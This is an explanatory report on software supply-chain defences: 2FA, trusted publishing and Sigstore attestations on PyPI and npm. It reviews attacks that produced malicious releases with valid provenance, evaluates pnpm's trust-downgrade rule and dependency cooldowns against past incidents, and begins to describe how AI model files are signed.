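PyPI's 2FA rule covered the whole of both years, so its introduction can't explain a difference between them unless the effect was delayed. NuGet's malware count fell the most, but NuGet offered trusted publishing only for the last few months of 2025. npm introduced it two months before NuGet, and its malware count more than doubled.

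The controls also target the wrong kind of malware to have caused a 43% fall. 2FA and trusted publishing protect existing projects from hijacking, but PyPI says that most of its malware arrives as new packages. An attacker who opens an account can set up 2FA for it. If takeovers made up as small a share of PyPI's malware in 2024 as they did of OpenSourceMalware's reports for most of the first quarter of 2026, preventing all of them would have reduced the count by less than 10%.

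The absolute numbers also make it unlikely that a drop in takeovers explains the decline. PyPI's count fell by 684 packages, while the security firm Endor Labs reported only 18 hijacked PyPI packages for 2025. Attackers would have had to hijack around 700 PyPI packages in 2024 for takeovers to account for the difference. PyPI's measures against new malicious packages, such as flagging suspicious names and blocking abused email domains, are a more plausible cause. These may be part of what ReversingLabs means by "additional security barriers".

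Displacement to npm could account for PyPI's whole decline. npm's count rose by at least 5,400, about eight times PyPI's fall of 684. If all 684 packages had moved to npm, users overall would have gained nothing, and most of npm's growth would still need another explanation. But many attackers use both registries. OpenSourceMalware describes campaigns that published on both simultaneously, including one with near-identical spikes on each in April 2026. It also found that PyPI's malware grew faster than npm's in early 2026, relative to its size, even though PyPI's controls were still in place.

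Changes in detection could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers uploaded the same amount of malware to PyPI in 2024 and 2025, but ReversingLabs found 70% of it in the first year and 40% in the second. Its count would fall by 43%. Sonatype counted about 3,900 malicious packages on PyPI in the first quarter of 2026 alone, more than four times what ReversingLabs found there in all of 2025. The Sonatype figure is based on the 18% share given in Crowdfund Insider's *Sonatype IDs 21,764 Open Source Malware Packages in Q1* (2026).

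ReversingLabs had no control group, such as a similar registry or set of packages without the new controls. Researchers could get one from npm's 2022 rollout by comparing takeovers of packages just above and just below the threshold of a million weekly downloads, excluding any with 500 or more dependents. The two groups should be similar except for the 2FA rule.

Takeovers may be too rare for this to work. If attackers hijack one in a thousand such packages each year and each group has 500 packages, even perfect protection would prevent only one takeover every two years. Registries could learn more by counting logins where someone entered the right password but failed the second step. Some of those logins would come from owners who had misplaced a phone, so staff would have to review a sample by hand, as Microsoft's specialists did.

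## Trusted publishing, Sigstore and malicious releases with valid signatures

The attackers who hijacked LiteLLM needed only a publishing token that its release pipeline stored. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token by letting the pipeline prove its identity each time it publishes. Sigstore, a public signing service, can use the same proof to sign the release, so anyone can check which pipeline produced it. In several attacks since 2024, both systems worked as designed, and the projects' pipelines published malware with valid signatures.

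### Publishing without a stored token

Many open-source projects build their releases on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks on GitHub's computers. Each task has a workflow file in the project's repository. To set up trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). PyPI requires much the same details.

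When the release workflow runs, GitHub can issue it an identity token, a signed statement that identifies the repository and workflow. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which compares it with the maintainer's settings. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token, valid for 15 minutes, which the workflow uses to upload the release.

Malicious code already running in the pipeline can still use the upload token before it expires. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing therefore advises maintainers to guard the workflow as carefully as they would a token. Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, considers trusted publishing safer than long-lived tokens but "not a panacea".

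### How Sigstore signs a release

With older signing tools such as PGP, a publisher creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking the signatures. The publisher has to keep the private key secret for years, and users have to find the right public key. PyPI dropped PGP signatures in May 2023 because nobody could verify many of the ones it held (PyPI, 2024).

The replacement, which PyPI launched in November 2024, uses Sigstore and needs no permanent keys. The process appears in PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for attestations and in Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), by the security firm that helped build the feature. A release from GitHub Actions goes through five steps:

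1. GitHub, as the identity provider, gives the workflow an identity token that vouches for its repository and file name.
2. The workflow creates a fresh pair of keys and sends the public key, with the identity token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity.
3. The workflow calculates the release file's digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the file's name and digest into an attestation, signs the attestation with the private key, and can then throw that key away.
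4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature. The log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change old ones.
5. PyPI verifies the attestation before accepting it, and a user's tool can do the same later. The tool checks that the digest matches the downloaded file, that the signature matches the certificate's public key, that the certificate names the expected workflow, and that the public logs contain the matching entries.

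People can sign in much the same way, with an ordinary Google or GitHub account as the identity.

The identity token is a secret that somebody else could misuse, so it can't serve as public proof. Fulcio's certificate gives users evidence of what the token contained, so they don't have to take PyPI's word for it.

Users have to trust Fulcio instead, much as web browsers trust the authorities that certify websites. Fulcio also lists its certificates in a public log, where a project could discover that Fulcio had issued one in its name to somebody else, but only if someone watches the log.

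### What a valid signature proves

PyPI defines a valid signature as "a proof of access to that identity while the package was built". If the identity is a pipeline, the signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, and that whoever signed it could use the pipeline's identity at the time. Provenance also links the package to the exact version of the source code that the pipeline started from. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* points out that, without provenance, many registries let maintainers enter any source link, whether or not the package came from there.

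A signature doesn't prove that the source code is harmless, that nobody interfered with the build, that the maintainers meant to publish, or that the named repository is trustworthy. PyPI's documentation gives the example of a repository called evil-sampleproject, whose owner could get a valid attestation as easily as anyone else. A tool that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept malware from a throwaway account. To reject it, the tool must also check that the package came from the expected repository.

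Often nobody verifies a package's signatures or attestations. When PyPI launched attestations, the Python installers pip and uv did not verify them. Trail of Bits said this had to change, because attestations protect people only if something verifies them. npm has a command that checks the signatures of installed packages, but users have to run it.

### How many publishers sign

Changes to registries' own rules and tools have been more effective at getting publishers to sign than publicity about attacks. The best evidence is *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), which examined signatures from 2015 to 2023 on PyPI, Maven Central, Hugging Face and Docker Hub (a registry of ready-to-run software images). The study period ended before PyPI adopted Sigstore.

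| Registry | Approach to signing | Items signed in 2023 | Valid signatures, as a share of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then dropped in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Optional, with no stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central's requirement produced far more signatures than any other approach, but over a quarter of them failed verification. About 71% of its files had a usable signature (the product of the two columns). On Hugging Face, where publishers sign individual changes to a repository, only 296 of 2.02 million changes had valid signatures, or about one in 6,800.

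Docker Hub's perfect score is partly a result of the method. Its tool refuses to upload a bad signature, so Schorlemmer and colleagues could check only whether an image had a signature, and they counted every signature as valid. Still, a good tool should prevent bad signatures. On Maven Central and PyPI, more than 99% of failures in 2023 involved keys that were expired, missing or otherwise faulty. Some maintainers had signed with a key that had already expired. Sigstore avoids most of these mistakes because publishers have no long-lived key to manage.

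The researchers also compared daily signing rates before and after several events. Signing fell on PyPI after March 2018, when the registry removed parts of its website that encouraged signing. It rose on Docker Hub after a September 2019 update that showed more information about an image's origin. The researchers found no significant change after a break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019, although more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts. They also found none after the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose compromised software updates reached US government agencies.

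These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of a registry's policy from the effects of other events at the time. For example, Docker Hub's signing rate also shifted slightly after PyPI's change in 2018, although PyPI's website should have had no effect on it. But the gap between Maven Central and the other registries is so large that a difference other than policy is unlikely to explain it.

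On the three registries that don't require signing, a package that had been signed once was about 40 times as likely as average to have its next release signed. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the main obstacle. Part of the difference probably arises because maintainers who care enough to sign once are likely to do it again.

Ease of use was also the advantage that practitioners mentioned most often in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people who worked on software security at 13 companies. Thirteen of them said their organisations used Sigstore. Six reported problems with the public log, mostly because it could reveal private information about a company's software. Others had reached limits on how many signatures the free service would create.

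Hardly any interviewees mentioned monitoring the logs, which is how a project would discover a false certificate. This is more worrying because they were unusually well informed. The researchers recruited through their own contacts in the signing community, and some interviewees had helped to develop Sigstore. A volunteer who maintains one npm package is even less likely to monitor a log.

Since October 2024, PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub has automatically signed releases by creating attestations for anyone who uses trusted publishing, unless they turn this off. Trail of Bits counted 19,578 projects with a trusted publisher that autumn, and PyPI reported more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. Trusted publishers uploaded over 20% of new files in 2025, and 17% of all uploads included an attestation. In 2023, after two decades of asking people to manage their own keys, only 0.2% of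 PyPI's files had a PGP signature, so the new default has done far more to increase signing.

### Malware from genuine pipelines

In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. The versions contained a cryptocurrency miner, according to the security firm Socket. The project used trusted publishing, and the first two versions came from its real pipeline with valid attestations. The attackers had tampered with the pipeline's cache, which stores files it reuses across builds, so the malicious code entered during the build and never appeared in the source repository.

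The company's chief executive said the attack seemed to have bypassed PyPI's signing. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits correctly replied that the attestations were valid. They accurately named the pipeline that had built the files. The disagreement shows that even a publisher can easily expect a signature to guarantee more than it does.

The attackers published the other two versions with an old PyPI token that the pipeline could still reach. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests that the token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. A project gets the full benefit of trusted publishing only if it also deletes its old tokens. PyPI doesn't require this, because some projects need both methods.

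A much larger attack of the same kind hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites, on 11 May 2026. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). One of the project's workflows had run an outsider's code with the project's privileges. A shared cache then carried malicious files into the release workflow, where the attackers' code used the pipeline's identity to publish the malicious versions.

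The provenance of all 84 releases named the correct repository, workflow and branch. The attack was part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, whose worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attackers got into the software company's GitHub environment but did not reach its customers' production systems.

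TanStack's tests caught a problem during the attack, and both workflow runs that published the malware failed, but the attackers' code had already used the pipeline's identity to publish it. According to the project behind the SLSA standard, an alert for any package that appears during a failed run could have shortened the exposure by hours. Such an alert would have taken little effort to set up, though attackers could avoid it by letting the run finish normally.

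In June 2026, GitHub changed a standard component of GitHub Actions to block the most common unsafe methods of fetching outsiders' code. GitHub (2026) says the change doesn't cover every unsafe method.

### When access to the source code is enough

Attackers who can change a project's source code may not need to interfere with the build. On 1 June 2026, someone used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review. The pipelines built the code and published it with valid provenance. According to Unit 42, the attack affected at least 32 npm packages, which together had about 80,000 weekly downloads.

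The GHAPPIER attack of September 2026 worked in a similar way on a small npm package called dforge-mcp. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, doesn't know how the attacker was able to change the source code, but suspects that a developer's computer was infected. The attacker altered the release workflow to publish automatically. One malicious version was the package's latest release for about 35 minutes. Its malicious code ran only when somebody started the program, and would have given the attacker remote control of the machine. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

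Mascellino sums up the weakness as "push access was publish access", meaning that anyone who could change the code in the repository could also publish it. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm, and described each step of the attack as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key".

Trusted publishing can therefore increase the number of people whose accounts an attacker could use. Suppose that two people can publish a package by hand and ten can change its source code, and that each account has a 1% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year. (These numbers are invented.) With publishing by hand, the chance that at least one useful account falls is about 2%:

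**1 − 0.99² = 2.0%**

If any of the ten can trigger a release through the pipeline, it is almost five times as high:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%**

Trusted publishing compares better if the project already publishes from a pipeline with a stored token. The same ten people could often already misuse that token by changing the workflow, so replacing it with trusted publishing adds little risk and removes some.

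This helps explain why the OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing Securely on npm* ranks publishing by hand, with strong 2FA, as the safest method for many projects. It especially recommends this method for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. But publishing by hand depends on the security of the maintainer's computer, which was compromised in the axios attack.

Matteo Collina, a maintainer of widely used JavaScript packages, says the group that hijacked axios also tried to trick him. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), he argues that trusted publishing would not have protected axios, because attackers who controlled the maintainer's computer could have acted as him on GitHub and obtained valid provenance. He considers provenance "worse than useless" then, because it makes the malware look credible. That is true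 for anyone who takes a valid signature to mean that a package is safe, but provenance does no harm to people who understand its limits.

Collina wants a second maintainer to approve each release of the most popular packages. Projects can already require something similar on GitHub by making the release workflow wait for named reviewers. This protects against a single stolen account better than any signature does, provided the attacker can't also approve the release or remove the requirement. npm's staged publishing is weaker, because the same person can make and approve a release.

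### Old repository names with new owners

Trusted publishing also depends on how a registry recognises a repository. In October 2026, the security firm Bloom Security reported that npm had been matching repositories by name rather than by a permanent ID. A GitHub name can pass to a new owner, for example when somebody deletes an account and another person registers the same name. npm could then mistake the new owner's pipeline for the original owner's. Expired email domains create the same problem, because another person can register them.

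In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. That averages under 7,000 lifetime downloads per package, so most were probably obscure or abandoned. Attackers could have hijacked these packages, but the figures don't show that any did.

GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw in npm on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. The company had known about the general problem since at least April, when it added permanent IDs to the identity tokens of new repositories to protect cloud services that rely on those tokens. GitHub (2026) explained at the time that a recycled name could give a new owner access meant for the old one.

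### Build isolation and its limits

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades how well a build system protects its builds and provenance. After the TanStack attack, several reports said the malicious packages had met build level 3, the standard's strict grade. The SLSA project replied that npm's provenance meets only level 2. Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the provenance, so an outsider can't forge it, but it doesn't require the service to keep one build from affecting another.

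SLSA level 3 requires builds to be isolated. One build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, or leave anything behind that influences a later build. The code in a build must not be able to reach the secrets that sign its provenance. TanStack's pipeline met none of these three requirements, and SLSA argues that a level 3 platform would have blocked the attackers' route.

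The argument is convincing for that route, even though it comes from the standard's maintainers. The attack depended on a shared cache, and level 3 forbids caches that work that way. But the attackers might still have succeeded by another route, because they could already run code with the project's privileges. SLSA's maintainers say the mistake that allowed this is outside the standard's scope.

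Isolating the build system would not have helped when attackers changed the source code, because even a perfectly isolated system would have built the malicious version.

| Malicious releases with valid provenance | What the attackers used | Would isolation have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first two versions | The pipeline's cache | Probably |
| TanStack | A shared cache and the pipeline's identity | Yes, according to SLSA |
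| Red Hat | An employee's GitHub account | No |
| GHAPPIER | The ability to change the source code | No |

To reach level 3 on GitHub, a project has to use a shared workflow that its own developers can't edit, so it must trust whoever controls that workflow. This protects against a careless or compromised developer, but one compromised workflow could affect every project that relies on it.

SLSA addresses attacks on source code with a separate set of requirements for recording whether a change was reviewed. A registry or user could then refuse releases whose source was not reviewed. This might have stopped the Red Hat releases, since the malicious changes skipped review. It would be much harder to apply to projects with only one maintainer, who has nobody to review the changes.

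An independent group can also build the same source code on its own machines, as F-Droid does for Android apps. Its version would not have included the malicious code from the Ultralytics or TanStack caches. If a project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, comparing the two versions would also expose the tampering. Like isolation, this does not protect against malicious source code.

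### Where signing helps

Signatures have already made investigations faster. During the Ultralytics attack, investigators could see from the public logs that the first two malicious versions came from the project's own workflow, not from a stolen token. They could therefore focus on the source code and the build, and they soon traced the problem to the cache. The later versions had no attestation and no matching activity in the repository, which suggested that the attacker had uploaded them with a token. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could follow the attack as it happened and afterwards.

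In the GHAPPIER case, Sigstore's log still records which source code change produced the malicious release. An attacker can delete a repository but can't remove that entry. Nobody has measured how much time such records save, but without them investigators would have to work out whether the attackers had used a token, the build or the source.

Signing can also expose impostors, because they can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. SLSA gives the example of dependency confusion. An installer that required provenance from the company's own repository would reject a public package with the same name as the company's internal one. The same check would catch a file altered on a mirror or on the registry. It would not help someone who mistypes a name and installs a typosquat, because the installer would have no expected repository to compare it with.

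Trusted publishing helps prevent attacks mainly by leaving fewer tokens to steal. If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing from a separate job, as PyPI recommends, the compromised security scanner would probably have found no publishing token. To compromise a release, the scanner would have had to run in the same job as the upload or tamper with the files that job received.

This benefit is still limited because about four fifths of the new files on PyPI in 2025 were uploaded without trusted publishing, which left thieves many other projects to target. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI began to consider revoking old tokens in projects that had switched to trusted publishing. If a token has gone unused through several releases, the maintainer has probably forgotten it, and revoking it would block the method that the attackers used to publish the last two malicious versions.

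## Whether installers can detect a stolen release from its publication records

The last two malicious Ultralytics versions had no attestations, although earlier releases did. An installer could refuse a release that lacks attestations when earlier ones had them. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has offered such a rule since November 2025.

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on ordinary packages and on past attacks. The rule would have missed most of the attacks, and the release it blocks most often is a genuine security fix. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have stopped more of those attacks without checking anyone's identity.

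### How pnpm compares releases

npm keeps a public record of each release, which may include evidence of how the publisher uploaded it. pnpm's original ranking puts a trusted publisher first, provenance second and no evidence last. Newer versions of pnpm also give credit for npm's staged publishing.

pnpm can refuse a release when any earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence, but this rule is off by default. Kochan's *pnpm 10.21* gives the example of a package that used to come from a trusted publisher and now has only provenance. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, the rule compares releases by publication date, not version number, which causes many of the false alarms.

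A thief who uploads a release with a stolen token bypasses the project's pipeline, so the release may lack the usual evidence, but a release that a maintainer publishes by hand also lacks it.

### What the rule blocks in ordinary use

Santos-Grueiro used pnpm to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. With the rule on, 16 of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%) failed to install. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0% to 4.5% and 4.1% to 11.7%, because a few blocked releases caused most of the failures.

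In 83 of the 92 failures, pnpm rejected one of the package's dependencies, not the package itself. Only 34 releases caused all 92 failures. Ten of these releases were backports, which are fixes to an older series of versions for users who can't move to the newest one. The backports caused 53 of the failures, and three of the ten fixed published security vulnerabilities.

The worst case is version 6.3.1 of semver, a package for comparing version numbers that has about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, its maintainers fixed a flaw that let an attacker stall a program with specially written text, and released the fix as version 7.5.2, with provenance. Many other packages still needed version 6, so in July a maintainer added the fix to that series and published it by hand as 6.3.1, without provenance.

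Because 7.5.2 came out first and has provenance, pnpm requires it of 6.3.1 too and rejects the fix as a "possible package takeover". Version 6.3.1 accounts for 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages and 29 of all 92 failures. The maintainers have not published a later 6.x version, so the problem persists for every package that needs the newest one. Going back to 6.3.0 would restore the vulnerable code.

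Users mostly deal with this by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37% of them exempted at least one release. About a quarter exempted semver. Most of those named only version 6.3.1, so the rule still applies to semver's other releases.

aube, another installer with the same rule, exempts 12 packages for all its users, including semver. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* calls the list a "wall of shame" and acknowledges that each exemption weakens the protection. One of the 12 is eslint-config-prettier, which attackers hijacked in 2025. It is among the few hijacked packages for which the rule would have raised an alarm.

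pnpm later added an age cutoff, which lets users skip the check for older releases (Kochan, in *pnpm 10.27*). The releases that blocked popular packages were all at least 629 days old in September 2026, so a one-year cutoff removed every one of those failures. It can't help with new backports. When the maintainers of uuid, a package for generating identifiers, backported a security fix to three older series in April 2026, they published one by hand and two through their pipeline. pnpm blocked only the first. The maintainers published it again through the pipeline five days later, and pnpm accepted it.

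### How many attacks the rule could flag

The rule can flag an attack only if an earlier release of the package had stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro checked how often this was the case, using npm's malware advisories for established packages that attackers later compromised. Of 1,654 such packages, 289 (17.5%) had provenance or a trusted publisher on an earlier release.

That percentage depends heavily on which campaigns are in the data. The packages come from only 33 incidents, and packages hit in the same incident tend to be alike because they often belong to the same organisation. In the five largest waves, the share with earlier evidence ranged from 0.8% to 97.7%. Two waves supplied about half of the 289, and without them the share falls to 9.3%. Santos-Grueiro therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole incidents, which gives an interval of 6.5% to 43.9%.

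At most, the rule would have flagged 507 of the 4,229 malicious versions in this data, or 12%. npm had deleted most of the evidence along with the malware, so this count assumes that the deleted versions had none. Attackers published another 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, as they did at TanStack. The rule would have flagged none of these, because their evidence was as strong as that of earlier versions.

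The potential coverage should grow as more projects adopt provenance. In three of the study's samples, 51% of popular npm packages had it, compared with 26% of randomly chosen packages. Wider adoption will also increase the number of packages in which a single manual release causes a false alarm. Of 188 packages that had ever published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, 19 later published one without it.

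### Twelve attacks with stolen credentials

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers published with stolen tokens or accounts. Two affected PyPI packages, which pnpm doesn't install, so the study applied the same comparison to PyPI's attestations. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all from the five incidents in which the package already had evidence. LiteLLM had none before its attack, so there was nothing to compare.

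pnpm's rule might have stopped fewer than 17 releases if the attackers had adapted to it. pnpm checks whether a release has provenance but not which repository the provenance names. With the access they had, the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 releases past the rule by adding evidence. For 13 of them, provenance from an unrelated repository would have been enough. The other two were the malicious axios releases, whose publishers controlled the account and could have changed the package's trusted publisher. The attackers had little reason to do any of this because so few users had turned the rule on.

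The rule also flagged 60 harmless releases published within 90 days of these attacks. Of these, 56 were LiteLLM releases that lacked the attestations the project had begun using after its own attack. On npm alone, the rule flagged 15 malicious releases and four harmless ones. The ratio is this good only because the comparison covers the months around known attacks. At other times there are far fewer attacks to find, but maintainers still publish by hand.

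Relaxing the rule does not solve the problem. If pnpm compared each release only with others in the same series, semver 6.3.1 would no longer have to match version 7. By Santos-Grueiro's estimate, this would prevent up to 59 of the 92 failed installs, but it would also let through three of the 17 malicious releases.

One of those three is axios 0.30.4. The real maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand, without provenance, and the attackers published 0.30.4 from the same account in the same way. The records differ only in the account's email address, which the attackers had changed. A rule that compared email addresses would have caught them, but it would also have raised 17 more alerts across the study's samples, and it has the same loophole as npm's 72-hour freeze.

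Registries have useful information about how each publisher logged in. npm and crates.io, the registry for Rust, let a project refuse all uploads made with tokens. This would have stopped 20 of the 41 malicious releases, but none of the 21 that came from hijacked accounts. The setting seems practical, since 18 of 26 sampled Rust packages with a trusted publisher used it. Santos-Grueiro also wants registries to publish the login method for each release, so that an installer could distinguish a maintainer's manual backport from an upload with a stolen token.

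### Why most signer-change alerts are false alarms

An installer could record who signed a package's last release and raise an alert if the signer changes, instead of looking for missing evidence. Santos-Grueiro tested this on packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io, Maven Central and RubyGems. The clearest results are for releases signed through Sigstore without a permanent key. The installer needs at least two such releases to compare signers, and 165 packages in the three pooled samples had them.

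If the installer compared the full identity on each certificate, 125 of the 165 packages (75.8%) would set off at least one alert. This is because the identity includes the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag that the workflow ran from. A branch is a line of development, and a tag is a label that projects often attach to a single version. If a project signs version 2.1.0 from a tag of that name and 2.1.1 from the next tag, the full identity changes even though the same workflow in the same repository signed both.

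| What the installer compares | npm packages with an alert | PyPI packages with an alert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, workflow file, and branch or tag | 67.1% | 83.7% | 75.8% |
| The same, but accepting any tag | 48.1% | 14.0% | 30.3% |
| Repository and workflow file | 20.3% | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Repository only | 10.1% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

Ignoring the branch or tag cuts the share from 75.8% to 13.9%. Accepting any tag helps much more on PyPI because about three quarters of PyPI packages sign only from tags, compared with 18% on npm. The checks that GitHub and PyPI provide already leave out the branch or tag, so users today don't see the 75.8% that a badly designed check would produce.

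The less sensitive versions would still not have caught the 12 attacks, because none of the malicious releases had a Sigstore signature and a check for changed signers skips releases with no signer. Comparing publishing accounts also fails, because in all 21 malicious npm releases for which the study could identify the account, that account had published the package before.

Comparing repositories would be more useful if added to pnpm's rule. In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, a rule that required evidence from the usual repository refused the same 17 malicious releases as pnpm's rule. It also refused at least 31 of the 34 releases that had blocked ordinary installs, so projects would have to publish their backports through the pipeline, as uuid eventually did.

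### What a one-day wait would have stopped

A cooldown makes an installer wait a set time before accepting a new release, and it relies on other people finding the malware first. In the 12 incidents, malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41.

| Hijacked packages | Earlier evidence | Flagged by pnpm's rule | Kept out by a one-day cooldown |
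|---|---|---|---|
| nx (2025) | Provenance | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| eslint-config-prettier (2025) | Provenance | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| axios (2026) | Trusted publisher | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Ultralytics (2024) | Attestation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| @rspack/core (2024) | Provenance | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Seven other incidents | None | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Total | | 17 of 41 | 36 of 41 |

On these figures the two defences together would have stopped all 41, because the rule flags the five releases that the cooldown misses. But the evidence is weakest for those five, because Santos-Grueiro could not observe that they lacked provenance and inferred it from other facts about the incidents. If they did have provenance, the rule would have added nothing to the cooldown.

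The cooldown's figure of 36 is more reliable, because many of the removal times are upper bounds and some of the malware may have disappeared sooner. The larger set of advisories gives a less favourable result, with 76% of malicious versions having an advisory within a day. That probably understates the benefit, since registries often remove a release before its advisory appears. Neither set includes undiscovered malware, against which a short wait is useless.

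A cooldown interferes less with genuine fixes than pnpm's rule does. It would have delayed semver 6.3.1 by a day, whereas the rule still blocks it more than three years later.

pnpm now applies a one-day cooldown by default, but not strictly. If no version that a project can use is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. Users who set the waiting time themselves get the strict version, which refuses. Combining the two defences carelessly can also cancel one of them. Of 588 repositories that had set both a cooldown and an age cutoff for the evidence rule, 157 had chosen a cutoff no longer than the cooldown. By the time a release was old enough to install, it was also too old to check.

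### How quickly cooldowns have spread

Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Of these, 135 (about 9%) adopted its optional cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026, most commonly with a delay of seven days. Another repository misspelled the setting and so had no delay.

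In July 2026, Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing an update to a new release, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). That is longer than any malicious release in the 12 incidents is known to have stayed online. However, the wait only delays Dependabot's own proposals, so it doesn't protect a developer who installs a package by hand.

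Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) found that, over 16 weeks, cooldowns were the new feature added by the most tools, including installers for Ruby and Elixir. Gooding's *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (2026) reports that Rust 1.100 was due to add an optional one. Cooldowns are meant to curb the quick adoption of new releases, which is common. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

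### If everybody waits

Cal Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to be attacked first. William Woodruff, whose 2025 essay popularised cooldowns, replies that they rely on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware quickly. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) sets out both positions.

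The answer depends on how people discover the malware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious release would normally get 1,000 installs an hour and 80% of users then adopt a one-day cooldown.

- If a company's scanner finds the malware after three hours, the number of infected installs falls from 3,000 to 600. Everyone who waited is safe, and nobody else is worse off.
- If the alarm comes only after 3,000 infected installs, because few victims notice anything, then those installs take 15 hours instead of three. The number of victims stays the same, and all of them are people who didn't wait.

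In the second case, if 90% of users waited, it would take 30 hours to reach 3,000 installs. The cooldown would run out before anyone raised the alarm.

Current practice is probably closer to the first case. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* credits companies such as Socket, Snyk and Aikido with detecting compromised packages early, and says npm usually removes them within hours. These companies download and inspect new releases whether or not ordinary users are waiting. But Datadog points out that code that does nothing during installation takes longer to discover, and expects patient attackers to delay their malware until the waiting period is over. Woodruff's estimate that a one-week cooldown would cut exposure by 80% to 90% is based on ten earlier attacks, carried out when attackers had little reason to plan for a cooldown.

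Paterson would prefer the registry to hold each new release in a queue for a few days, notify the project's maintainers of it, and let scanners and volunteers examine it. The queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns and give maintainers time to stop a release they had not made. npm's scan before publication is a much shorter version of this delay. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

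Either kind of delay needs an exception for urgent security fixes. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot, Renovate (a similar tool) and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, can now lift a cooldown in response to a security advisory. An attacker might try to obtain a false advisory to get malware through sooner. One reader of Brockmeier's article thought this unlikely to appeal to attackers, because an advisory would draw attention to the malicious release.

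## Signing AI models and what the signature leaves out

Installers can delay a package while scanners and researchers read its code. An AI model has much less code to read because it consists mostly of numbers. Since 2025 a few companies have signed their models so that users can check that the files are the ones the company released. The signature does not protect against harmful behaviour that the model learned before the company signed it.

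### How a publisher signs a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for model signatures. A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The signing program computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate small file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model.

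A user's program checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each downloaded file and compares the results with the list:

**Verified = (the manifest's signature is valid) and (every file's hash matches the manifest)**

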